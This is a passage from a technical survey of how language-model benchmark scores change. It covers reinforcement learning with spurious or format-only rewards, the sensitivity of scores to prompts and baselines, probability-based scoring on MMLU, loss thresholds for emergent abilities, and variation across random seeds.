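In this section, scores jump as a model of fixed size is trained for more steps. The training is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some of its own answers instead of giving it text to imitate. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters and extra pretraining on mathematics. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 49.4% to 78.5% in 300 steps.

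### How a program rewards an answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and the program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each solution with the others for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

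If two of eight solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution has an advantage of 1.7 and each incorrect one −0.6, so training makes the correct ones more probable and the incorrect ones less so. If all eight are incorrect, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

A grading program has to find the final answer before it can check it. Qwen's standard prompt asks the model to put that answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box, as in `\boxed{13}`. If the grader reads only the box, a solution ending "so the distance is 13" scores zero even if 13 is correct. A solution that reaches the length limit before the box also scores zero. A model can therefore improve its score just by learning to finish with a box.

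Some developers reward format explicitly. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which popularized this kind of training on base models, received rewards for both accuracy and format, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025).

### Rewarding the format alone

In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model gains from learning the answer format. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards for right answers and another with rewards for any answer in valid mathematical form. The two copies improved equally for about the first 15 steps, and then the copy rewarded for format levelled off. The researchers attribute about 85% of the total improvement to these first steps.

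Equal progress does not prove that both copies were learning only the format. Xin and colleagues also measured the share of MATH-500 answers in the required form. Assuming that all other answers scored zero, dividing accuracy by this share gives the last column:

| Reward during training | Answers in the required form | Accuracy | Accuracy of well-formed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 87.3% | 61.7% | 71% |
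| Format only | 96.3% | 70.1% | 73% |
| Right answers | 95.0% | 74.0% | 78% |

If well-formed answers had stayed 71% accurate, better formatting would have added 6.4 points with the format reward and 5.4 points with the reward for right answers. The actual gains were 8.4 and 12.3 points, so by this estimate, formatting accounts for less than half of the gain from ordinary training, which rewards right answers.

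The untrained model's score also depended on how software picked its tokens. It was 50.8% when software always took the most probable token and 61.7% when it sampled with some randomness. The model trained on right answers scored about 74% with either method, so sampling alone cut the apparent gain from training by about half. The untrained model may have scored lower without sampling because it repeated itself more. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math models tend to repeat themselves, and that rewarding them for not doing so improved their scores.

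The format reward did not work equally well for every model. These are average scores on MATH-500 and two smaller sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023:

| Base model | Untrained | Format reward | Right-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 36.6% | 51.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 56.2% | 62.6% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with extra training | 18.7% | 30.4% | 38.7% |
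| Mathstral 7B | 23.6% | 27.7% | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 0.3% | 13.2% | 13.1% |

The format reward produced 91% of the gain from the ordinary reward for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 59% for Llama and 44% for Mathstral. DeepSeek-Math is the clearest case of the answer format hiding a skill. Its MATH-500 score rose from 1.0% to 27.4% under a reward that did not depend on whether its answers were right.

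### One model with three prompts

Changing the prompt can raise a score as much as training does. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the same five tests with different prompts. The model averaged 0.0% with DeepSeek's template, which presents a conversation where an assistant puts its reasoning in one pair of tags and its answer in another. It averaged 26.5% with Qwen's own template and 38.2% with the question alone. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model did best with the question alone because Qwen's pretraining data contained questions followed directly by their answers.

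They then trained the model with Qwen's template for 27 hours on eight graphics processors, which brought the average to 51.4%.

| Test | Qwen template | Bare question | After training | Share of gain recovered by the bare question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 50.6% | 69.0% | 80.0% | 63% |
| OlympiadBench | 16.6% | 34.7% | 41.0% | 74% |
| Minerva Math | 9.9% | 21.3% | 30.1% | 56% |
| AMC | 38.6% | 45.8% | 62.7% | 30% |
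| AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 20.0% | 43.3% | 12% |
| Average | 26.5% | 38.2% | 51.4% | 47% |

(The paper prints 0.2% for the bare question on AIME, but its average is only possible with 20.0%.)

Removing the template recovers 11.7 points of the 24.9-point average gain without any training, leaving 13.2 points. The split depends on the starting prompt. If the baseline were DeepSeek's template, the gain would be 51.4 points, and removing the template would recover 74% of it.

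The remaining 13.2-point gain is probably an overestimate, because the AIME score comes from a single run on 30 questions. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran the same trained model on AIME ten times, and its average score was 28.0%. Using that score, the five-test average after training would be 48.4%, about 10 points above the average with the bare question.

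A better prompt can do more than fix the answer format. Shao and colleagues found that a prompt of "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless placeholder text, raised the same model's MATH-500 score from 49.4% to 68.8%, while the share of answers the grader could read rose only from 78.9% to 84.1%. If accuracy among readable answers had stayed the same, the score would have risen by about 3 points, not 19. Another prompt, which introduced each question with "Math Problem:", raised accuracy even though it made fewer answers readable. The prompts must also have affected how the model worked on the problems.

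Training made the choice of prompt matter much less. Liu and colleagues tested a smaller Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and measured average scores of 7.9%, 24.2% and 33.1% with the three prompts before training. Training on suitable questions raised all three to about 40%. They conclude that a badly matched template destroys an ability, which training then rebuilds.

### Random rewards

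Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that contained no information about the answers. When each solution had a 50% chance of a reward regardless of its content, the MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding any answer in a box raised it by 13.8 points, and rewarding particular wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

Shao and colleagues traced the effect of random rewards to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far training can usefully move a token's probability in one round. Without clipping, random rewards should have no overall effect, because a solution is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one. Their limit was 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024, but for a token at 0.85 the limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore holds back rare tokens more than common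 ones, and the model drifts towards what it already tends to write.

When the researchers turned clipping off, random rewards no longer brought consistent gains, although some runs improved by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar drift in a much simpler problem with two equally good options, where GRPO came to favour whichever started out more probable. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise reports that random rewards with clipping mainly change how widely a model spreads its probability.

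One useful habit that grew stronger in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing Python code and predicting its output without running it. Before training, 65% of the model's MATH-500 solutions contained Python code, and it was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this would have added about 10 points to the score, roughly half of the gain. The researchers got a similar effect without training by making every solution begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised the score to 64.4%.

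Other model families did not write code this way, or got worse results when they did. One version of OLMo 2 wrote code in 98% of its solutions, but was right 21% of the time with code and 40% without. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers almost never helped the Llama and OLMo models that Shao and colleagues tested, while rewards for right answers did help OLMo. The Llama and Mathstral models that improved with Xin and colleagues' format reward had already received extra training on mathematics, which may explain why they responded better.

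Qwen may also have seen some of the test questions before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that such contamination makes results unreliable, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the effect of spurious rewards to memorised answers. The second paper counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That definition would also include questions where the model had only learned to put its answer in a box.

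Results on newer questions make memorisation a plausible partial explanation. On AIME 2025, which was released after the models, training with rewards other than the one for correct answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. But a stronger habit of writing code would also be less likely to help with hard new questions, so these results do not establish that memorisation played a part.

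### Correcting the starting score

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They found that most reported much lower starting scores than the models got in official or standardised tests. In several cases, the original model, when tested properly, scored higher than the trained model. The likely causes included poor prompts, failure to extract answers, unsuitable sampling settings and short length limits.

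Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a MATH-500 score of 64.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, against Shao and colleagues' 49.4%. Using the higher score as the baseline changes the results considerably:

| Reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| The model's own most common answers | 76.5% | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Selected wrong answers | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 |
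| Random | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Any boxed answer | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |

With the Lorem ipsum score of 68.8% as the baseline, the gain from the format reward would disappear, the gain from rewarding right answers would be halved, and random rewards would add only 2 points.

This comparison mixes two test set-ups. Chandak and colleagues did not retest the trained models, whose scores might also have risen with better settings. Liu and colleagues' trained model scored 80.0% on MATH-500 in their own test and 79.4% in Hochlehnert and colleagues' test, while the untrained model's score rose from 50.6% to 64.3%. The better settings seem to have helped mainly the untrained model, which suggests that the problem is small, though this is only one case.

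Training still raised scores after the correction. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The models scored 76.5% to 79.4% on MATH-500, 12 to 15 points above the base model, and gained 10 to 15 points on OlympiadBench and 13 to 18 on Minerva Math. The grader accepted equivalent expressions instead of requiring an exact string, so these gains probably did not come from notation alone.

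On AIME 2025, however, the same three models scored 7.8% to 10.7% after training, compared with 8.7% before. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to older tests. By contrast, Open Reasoner Zero, which started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 0.0% to 15.7% on AIME 2025 and from 64.6% to 83.9% on MATH-500.

The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using random or otherwise uninformative rewards as a control. If these improve the score as much as rewards for correct answers do, the improvement is poor evidence for the training method. The paper also recommends testing several model families. *Mirage or Method?* (ICLR 2026) similarly links the conflicting findings to how well a model suits the task.

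### New skills or more reliable ones

The gains that remain over a better baseline could come from new skills or from more reliable use of old ones. One test is to give the model many attempts at each problem and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. Xin and colleagues found that an untrained Qwen model solved 94.0% of MATH-500 with 64 attempts, and that training on right answers raised this only to 94.4%. They conclude that training brings out existing knowledge, but 94% leaves little room to improve. On the harder AIME 2024, the number of problems solved rose from 19 to 22 out of 30, which is compatible with either explanation.

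Hochlehnert and colleagues' results for DeepScaleR, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, also suggest that reinforcement learning made the model more reliable. Its AIME 2024 score rose by 9.0 points with one attempt per problem but by only 0.2 points with ten. On AIME 2025, the gains were 4.4 and 2.2 points.

Small gains in the reliability of each step can still look like a new ability, because they multiply over a long solution. On a test with one attempt per problem, a model that succeeds 0.6% of the time would seem to lack the ability, although it would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) examines whether the reasoning that emerges in reinforcement learning comes from new skills or more reliable steps.

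DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best evidence here that large gains need not come from learning the answer format. Liu and colleagues compared it with its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 500 MATH problems. Most of the base model's wrong answers became right, while the number of badly formatted answers increased.

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes the habit of stopping to reconsider as arising spontaneously during reinforcement learning, but Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote "wait" and "Aha!" in some of its solutions before this training. They also found that much of the growth in answer length under GRPO could come from the algorithm itself. GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so long wrong answers get a smaller penalty per token.

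Most of the other experiments were short runs on small open models, and Shao and colleagues limit their claim about existing abilities to training on that scale. A model's earlier training clearly matters. In Liu and colleagues' tests, reinforcement learning raised the average score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 3.3% to only 6.8%. After further pretraining on mathematical text and on questions joined to their answers, the same model rose from 0.1% to 20.7%, so its starting score did not predict the larger gain.

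## Multiple-choice tests scored by probability instead of right or wrong

On a multiple-choice test, researchers can score the probabilities a model gives the options instead of its final choice. These probabilities can improve gradually while the choice stays wrong, so scoring them should remove any jumps in ability caused only by all-or-nothing scoring. The jumps on MMLU remain under probability scoring, which suggests that they also have another cause.

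### Two continuous scores

The probability of the correct choice is the model's probability for the right option, usually as a share of its total for all the options. The Brier score also depends on how the model divides the rest among the wrong options. For one question,

Brier score = sum over the options of (probability − correct value)²

The correct value is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so a model that gives the right option a probability of 1 scores 0. The LaMDA figures given earlier are averages of the squared differences over the options. The studies below use the sum instead, so giving four options equal probabilities scores 0.75.

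Here is an invented question on which D is correct:

| Model | A | B | C | D | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1.32 |
| Medium | 45% | 10% | 5% | 40% | 0 | 0.58 |
| Large | 40% | 5% | 5% | 50% | 1 | 0.42 |

Most of the improvement happens between the small and medium models, but accuracy stays at 0 because A is still the top choice. The much smaller improvement from the medium to the large model raises accuracy from 0 to 1.

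As with LaMDA, a model's Brier score can improve while it is still guessing. In a four-option example from Du and colleagues, where each letter is correct equally often, a model that always gives A 100% averages 1.5, while one that gives each letter 25% gets a better score of 0.75. But the probability of the correct choice averages 25% in both cases, as it does for any model that gives the same probabilities for every question.

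### A threshold in the loss

Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, up to 2.5 or 3 trillion, and evaluated the copies on six English and six Chinese tests. They also trained 28 smaller models on 33 to 500 billion tokens each.

The researchers plotted the scores against pretraining loss. Models of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same on all twelve tests. When the researchers plotted the scores against compute instead, the curves for different sizes separated on most tests. On eight tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese translation of GSM8K, and a Chinese exam collection called C-Eval), all three models did about as well as guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. The 28 smaller models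 never did clearly better than guessing on these four tests.

The researchers then rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the correct choice and by the Brier score. The trend in both measures changed at the same loss as the trend in accuracy. The Brier score had improved before that point, but only towards 0.75, which a model can reach without reading the questions. The flat probability of the correct choice is stronger evidence of a threshold. If the models had assigned even slightly more probability to the right options than chance before the threshold, the average over MMLU's 14,042 test questions should have risen above 25%.

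On this basis, Du and colleagues redefined emergence in terms of loss. An ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower pretraining loss have it. With L for the loss, η for the threshold and scores rescaled so that guessing counts as 0,

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where f rises as L falls. For models trained on a fixed number of tokens, they combine this with a standard scaling law for N parameters:

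L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would still have, and N₀ and α are positive constants. The score rises above its minimum when N exceeds N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

In a hypothetical example, L∞ is 1.7, a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 2.5, and the part of the loss above 1.7 halves with every tenfold increase in model size. The loss then reaches 2.2 at about 4.8 billion parameters. If more training text lowers the whole curve by 0.1, the loss reaches 2.2 at about 2.6 billion parameters instead. The same loss threshold can therefore appear at different model sizes, as Wei and colleagues found for Gopher and Chinchilla.

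The threshold of 2.2 applies only to this mixture of text and this tokenizer. Du and colleagues warn that losses on different texts are not directly comparable and that instruction tuning can raise scores on MMLU and GSM8K. In the fine-tuning experiments on 56 models, models with a twenty-third of the original compute could do better than chance on MMLU after practice on exam questions, even though such models would normally have a higher pretraining loss. So the threshold seems to depend on how much exam-like text a model has seen as well as on how well it predicts text in general.

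### Probabilities of letters

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same resistance to a change of metric in models from many developers. Across their 56 models, MMLU scores still rose sharply with compute under the Brier score. So did scores on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag when the models had to answer by letter. Scoring the text of the options gave a smoother rise, even though each answer still counted as simply right or wrong. For MMLU, the combinations look like this:

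| | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Letter format | Sharp rise | Sharp rise |
| Cloze format | Smoother rise | Not reported |

Changing the format had an effect that changing the metric did not, probably because all the letter scores use the same four numbers, the probabilities of A, B, C and D. If a model has not learned symbol binding, those numbers are unrelated to the right answer, whatever the model knows. The model might give "ileum" a high probability as the name of a part of the small intestine but have no preference for the letter beside it, so even a continuous score, which can reveal a weak preference for the right letter, would not show that the model knows the answer.

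This explanation is an inference that neither study tested directly. It fits the results of the smaller Chinchilla models, which did no better than an even split among the letters even when the question contained the answer. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) adds evidence from a single training run. By 70,000 steps, the model could complete sentences with facts it had learned, and by 85,000 it could answer open questions. It could not handle multiple-choice questions until 99,000 steps, or multiple-choice questions with a negation until 868,000.

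Those results also show that sentence completion is an imperfect measure of a model's knowledge. The researchers took facts that the model first got right on another task and checked whether it also got them right on a given task by the step they expected. It did for 72% of facts on multiple-choice questions but only 32% on sentence completion. Once the model had learned the multiple-choice format, many facts were apparently easier to recognise than to produce.

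Two of Du and colleagues' results fit the letter explanation less well. GSM8K requires a written number, so symbol binding cannot explain why its scores began to rise at about the same loss. RACE, a reading comprehension test with prompts similar to MMLU's, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that this is because RACE is easier, since it provides a passage containing the information while MMLU requires wide knowledge. But difficulty cannot explain why the same ARC and HellaSwag questions produced a jump in one format and not in the other.

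The paper does not specify how the models answered RACE. If the researchers scored the text of the options, RACE did not require symbol binding and there is no conflict. If they scored letters, the models could already use letters at a loss above 2.2, and MMLU must have stayed flat for some other reason. GSM8K and MMLU may agree by coincidence. The four tests with a threshold are two kinds of test in two languages, so their agreement is less striking than four independent matches would be.

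Researchers could test this explanation by applying the same metrics to the text of the answers. Using Du and colleagues' saved models, they could calculate accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score from each option's text, adjusting for length. If these scores became better than chance before the loss fell to 2.2, the models had knowledge that the letter format didn't reveal. If the scores also began to improve only at 2.2, the models probably acquired the knowledge at that point. OLMo's cloze accuracy on MMLU was above chance from early in training, which makes the first result more likely.

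### From log-probability to accuracy

Removing the answer letters does not make accuracy easy to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the steps that turn a model's probability for the right answer into its accuracy, to find where the connection with compute weakens. The study used five model families, including Pythia and OLMo, and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

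For each question, they calculated how closely the score followed training compute within a family. A rank correlation of 1 means that every increase in compute improved the score. This is what happened on ARC-Challenge, where the default settings they used score the text of the options:

| Score for one question | How to calculate it | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the right answer | ln P(right answer) | About 90% |
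| Probability of the right answer | P(right answer) | About 90% |
| Share among the options | P(right answer) / total P of all options | About 40% |
| Brier score | Sum of squared differences, using the shares | Little change |
| Accuracy | 1 if the right answer has the largest share, otherwise 0 | Lower still |

Removing the logarithm changes nothing in this table because it leaves the models in the same order. Most of the loss in predictability comes from dividing the correct option's probability by the total for all the options, a step that comes before answers are marked right or wrong. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. Across benchmarks, model families and ways of summarising the correlations, the order of the scores from most to least predictable held in 82% to 90% of cases, depending on the type of correlation.

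The share depends on the wrong options, whose probabilities also change with scale. In an invented example, a larger model gives the right answer ten times the probability that a smaller one does, but gives one wrong answer forty times as much:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer 1 | Wrong answer 2 | Wrong answer 3 | Share of right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.03% | 0.02% | 50% | 1 |
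| Larger model | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 25% | 0 |

The log-probability of the right answer clearly improves, while accuracy falls from 1 to 0 and the Brier score worsens from 0.35 to 0.84. Even the right answer's exact share of the probability may not be enough to tell whether the model chooses it. If the right answer has 40%, the model chooses it when the three wrong options have 20% each, but not when one of them has 50%.

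In the real models, the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rose together. A larger model presumably gets better at recognising what kind of answer a question calls for, which raises the probability of every plausible option. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately for every question. They don't know whether this would work, and they didn't try to predict larger models' scores from smaller ones.

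Their result partly weakens the earlier claim by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo that a better metric can make performance predictable. On these tests, the Brier score followed compute more closely than accuracy did, but including the wrong options still weakened its relationship with compute. The log-probability of the right answer avoids that problem, but some of its improvement may reflect fluency rather than knowledge.

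Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues also argue that shifts in probability between wrong options do not cancel out over a whole test, because a shift can change accuracy or leave it unchanged, depending on the question. Apple's *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* suggests that test averages can still be fairly regular. It corrected accuracy for guessing and then fitted the same kind of curve as for HumanEval. Its forecast for ARC-Challenge was off by 0.7 percentage points, and its average error over twelve tests was 2.0 points.

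The two findings are compatible, since a test's average can follow a smooth curve even when many of its questions do not. The Apple study also leaves out the hardest cases. Its twelve tests do not include MMLU, its multiple-choice tests appear to use the text of the options, and its curves start, as with HumanEval, only after a score has risen above chance.

### Easy and hard questions in opposite directions

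A flat average can also hide changes that cancel out. Wu and Lo looked for such changes on MMLU, using 56 models from a partly different set of families. They scored each question by

score = −(1 − share of the right answer)²

which ignores how a model divides the rest among the wrong options. A perfect answer scores 0 and an even split among four options scores −0.56. The average on MMLU still rose sharply under this score, at about 3 × 10²² FLOPs.

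They then sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. As compute increased, scores on the easiest questions rose and fell (an inverted U), then rose again. Scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose (a U). Below the threshold, the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the average stayed flat. The average began to climb at about the point where scores on the easy questions stopped falling. Five BIG-Bench tasks, including arithmetic, showed this pattern to varying degrees.

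For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a known pattern in which networks, as they grow, first do worse on new data because they fit noise, then do better. For the hard ones, they suggest that models first learn a simpler task that leads them to the wrong answer. Their example asks where heat "doesn't flow from" under the second law of thermodynamics. On average, models below the threshold assigned a probability of 18% to the right answer, "cold to hot without external energy", and 29% to the same answer with "hot" and "cold" swapped, which is consistent with missing the negation. But they also assigned 29% to "cold to hot ever", which missing the negation does not explain.

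A weakness of this analysis is that the scores of the models below the threshold also determined which questions counted as easy. A shared preference for one letter could then produce both trends without any knowledge. Suppose that small and large models split their probability evenly, while medium-sized ones always give C 40% and the other letters 20% each:

| Model | Questions with answer C | Other questions | All questions |
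|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −0.56 | −0.56 | −0.56 |
| Medium | −0.36 | −0.64 | −0.57 |
| Large | −0.56 | −0.56 | −0.56 |

Sorting by average score would label the questions whose answer is C easy and the rest hard. The easy curve would rise and then fall, the hard curve would fall and then rise, and the average would barely change. Something similar may be happening in Wu and Lo's sample questions, where C is the right answer to four of the six from the easiest group and none of the six from the hardest. Twelve hand-picked questions are weak evidence, but counting the correct letters in each group, or shuffling the options and testing again, would show whether letter preferences matter.

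Rounding may have added to the problem. For the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, the published probabilities on all twelve sample questions differ by a factor of about 2.7 or a power of it, as they would if the software had rounded their logarithms to whole numbers. The researchers ran the models with 16-bit numbers, which are imprecise. A negligible preference could then appear as 48% for one letter and 17% for each of the others. The probabilities for the model with 1 billion parameters don't show this pattern.

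The opposite trends did not appear on ARC or HellaSwag, where performance improved steadily with scale. Wu and Lo attribute this to the kinds of questions in those tests, but the standard versions of both use cloze, so a preference for certain letters could not have affected them. Such a preference may not explain the BIG-Bench results, but any preference that the smaller models share, such as one for common words, could have a similar effect. The trends also depend on how answers are scored. The hardest groups no longer showed a clear U when scored by accuracy. None of the groups in arithmetic or in a set of Persian questions got worse with scale when probabilities were taken over the whole vocabulary instead of only the options.

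Wu and Lo also used the two trends to forecast the jump. Using only models below the threshold, they fitted one curve to performance on the easiest third of the questions and another to performance on the hardest third. They then averaged the curves and converted the result to accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted a rise, while a standard S-shaped curve fitted to accuracy did not.

The shape of the fitted curves accounts for part of this success. The researchers used a parabola for the hard questions, and a parabola that falls and begins to level off must eventually rise. They chose it because they expected a U-shape, and more flexible curves forecast poorly. They also located the threshold by looking at the larger models' scores. When they moved the cutoff for MMLU from about 3 × 10²² to 2 × 10²² FLOPs, the forecast failed with their original settings but worked with a simpler curve for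 the easy questions.

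## The same model trained from different random starts

Nearly all the curves so far rest on a single training run at each model size. A number called the seed determines the random values that fill the network before training and the order in which the training text is shuffled, so two runs with different seeds produce different models even if everything else is identical. If those models differ greatly in some ability, a jump from one size to the next may partly reflect a lucky run.

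Suppose that each run either learns a task and scores 80%, or fails and scores 0%, and that larger models learn it more often:

| Model size | Runs that learn the task | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 10% | 8% | 0% |
| 10× | 30% | 24% | 0% |
| 100× | 60% | 48% | 80% |
| 1,000× | 90% | 72% | 80% |

The average score across random starts rises steadily with model size, but a researcher who trains only one model per size can't see this. Their curve jumps from 0% to 80% at the first size whose run happens to succeed. About a quarter of the time, a larger model would fail after a smaller one had succeeded, and the ability would seem to appear and then disappear.

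An average of 48% could also mean that every run scores about 48%, so researchers have to look at the spread of scores across many runs. If each run improves gradually with model size, the scores cluster around one value that rises as models get larger. If each run either learns the task or fails, the scores form two clusters, and model size changes the share of runs in the higher one.

### Adding numbers longer than any in training

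In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues looked for two peaks by training small networks from scratch with hundreds of different seeds. In one task, they trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers, so success required a procedure that works beyond the training lengths. To help, they had the networks write each answer backwards, so that each carry was worked out before it was needed, and added markers to the prompt to show which digits belonged together.

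The researchers varied the number of layers and, separately, the number of attention heads in each layer. At many sizes, the exact-match scores formed a high cluster and a low cluster. The most common score jumped at a certain size, much as scores do in the published curves of emergent abilities. Except between two and three layers, the share of runs that scored above 20% rose gradually over the same range, and so did the average score of those runs.

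Zhao and colleagues also drew ordinary scaling curves, each using the same seed at every model size. On a second task, counting, one seed gave a steep jump and another gave nearly a straight line. They had picked the most extreme seeds out of hundreds, so these curves show that both shapes can occur but not how often. They point out that a seed has no meaningful connection from one size to the next, so each curve is a series of separate random draws. Average accuracy on the counting task fell over some ranges of size because fewer runs succeeded there, not because the successful runs got worse.

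A grammar task helps to explain why runs split into two groups instead of spreading out. The networks learned to turn statements into questions, and every training example fitted two rules. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main clause's auxiliary verb. Both turn "The dog has chased the cat that can swim" into "Has the dog chased the cat that can swim?" But the first rule turns "The dog that can swim has chased the cat" into "Can the dog that swim has chased the cat?" A network can't easily learn half of either rule, so on test sentences like this one it scores about 0% if it has learned the first rule and about 100% if it has learned the other.

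### Scoring the worst token in an answer

Exact match on such long answers could have produced the two peaks by itself, so Zhao and colleagues rescored the addition runs with a continuous metric:

error = average, over the test answers, of the largest loss on any token of the answer

They used the largest loss because mistakes are rare in a long answer and an average would hide them. For example, one model might give 39 of an answer's 40 tokens a probability of 99.9% and the other token 5%, while another model gives every token 92.7%. Both have an average loss of about 0.076. If software always takes the most probable token, the second model gets the answer right and the first almost certainly doesn't. The largest loss is 3.0 for the first model and 0.076 for the second.

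This score has no cutoff, so a small change in the probabilities always causes a small change in the score. The addition runs still formed two peaks. They also formed two peaks when the researchers scored each answer by the lowest probability of any correct token, but that is weaker evidence because converting losses to probabilities can create peaks. Losses of 5 and 10 both correspond to probabilities below 1%, and losses of 0.01 and 0.05 to probabilities above 95%, so evenly spread losses would become probabilities clustered near 0 and 100%. On the counting task, the failed runs were more spread out under the loss score and formed a wide bump.

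The argument that a smoother metric removes the jump does not hold for these tasks. Each finished model either can do long additions or cannot, but the chance of training one that can do them changes smoothly. In a summary for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Zhao and colleagues wrote that "the switch isn't really sudden at all", which is true of that chance but not of individual models.

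The two peaks appeared abruptly. In the smallest networks, no run could handle the longer numbers. At three layers, or at two heads per layer, some runs did very well, although most runs succeeded only in larger networks. Zhao and colleagues interpret this point as the minimum capacity the task requires. That is plausible, particularly since one-layer networks of every width failed the longer counting problems despite near-perfect scores at the lengths they were trained on. But layers can only be added one at a time, so some abruptness is unavoidable. Resolution also matters, as it does in code generation, because the true success rate could be as high as 1.5% even if none of 200 runs succeeds.

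### Format failures in a retrained Qwen model

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues imitated repeated runs. They replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer of the base model Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about 500 million parameters, with random numbers. The output layer turns the network's internal state into a probability for each token. They then trained the whole model on mixtures of news text and MMLU practice questions, using 80 different random replacements for each mixture.

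| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | MMLU scores of the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or higher |
| Above 20% | All around 25% or higher |

In most MMLU results, the floor is 25%, the score for guessing. Here a run could score 0%, meaning it produced no valid choices. With g at zero in the earlier formula, a run that gives a letter 2% of the time and guesses when it does scores 0.5%, while a run that always gives a letter and still guesses scores 25%. The two runs differ only in f, the share of answers in the required form.

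The experiment therefore shows directly whether a model learned the answer format. With 10% MMLU data, the same model trained on the same mixture either learned to answer with a letter or did not, depending on the random values its top layers started from. Some runs in the upper group scored above the 25% expected from guessing, so they had also recovered some knowledge. None had to learn much new material, since the original model scored 39.5% before the researchers reset its layers.

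However, the usual scoring method, which compares only the four letters, would probably have hidden this split, because the failed runs would also have scored about 25%. The published jumps on MMLU rise from 25%, so a split between 0% and 25% is not evidence that those jumps also depend on luck.

The distribution of losses on the MMLU answers also had two peaks. For the mixture with 10% MMLU data, Zhao and colleagues found a clear departure from a single peak (p < 0.001) using Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of values is from the closest single-peaked distribution. Berti and colleagues report the same result for the 20% mixture. The poor runs all had accuracies near zero, but their losses fell into separate groups.

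This rules out right-or-wrong scoring as the cause of the two peaks, but it doesn't show that the groups differed in knowledge. As on BIG-Bench, the loss can fall when a model learns only the answer format. If the researchers measured the loss on the correct letter, and a run split its probability evenly among the four letters, its loss would fall from 6.0 to 1.39 as the total probability of those letters rose from 1% to 100%.

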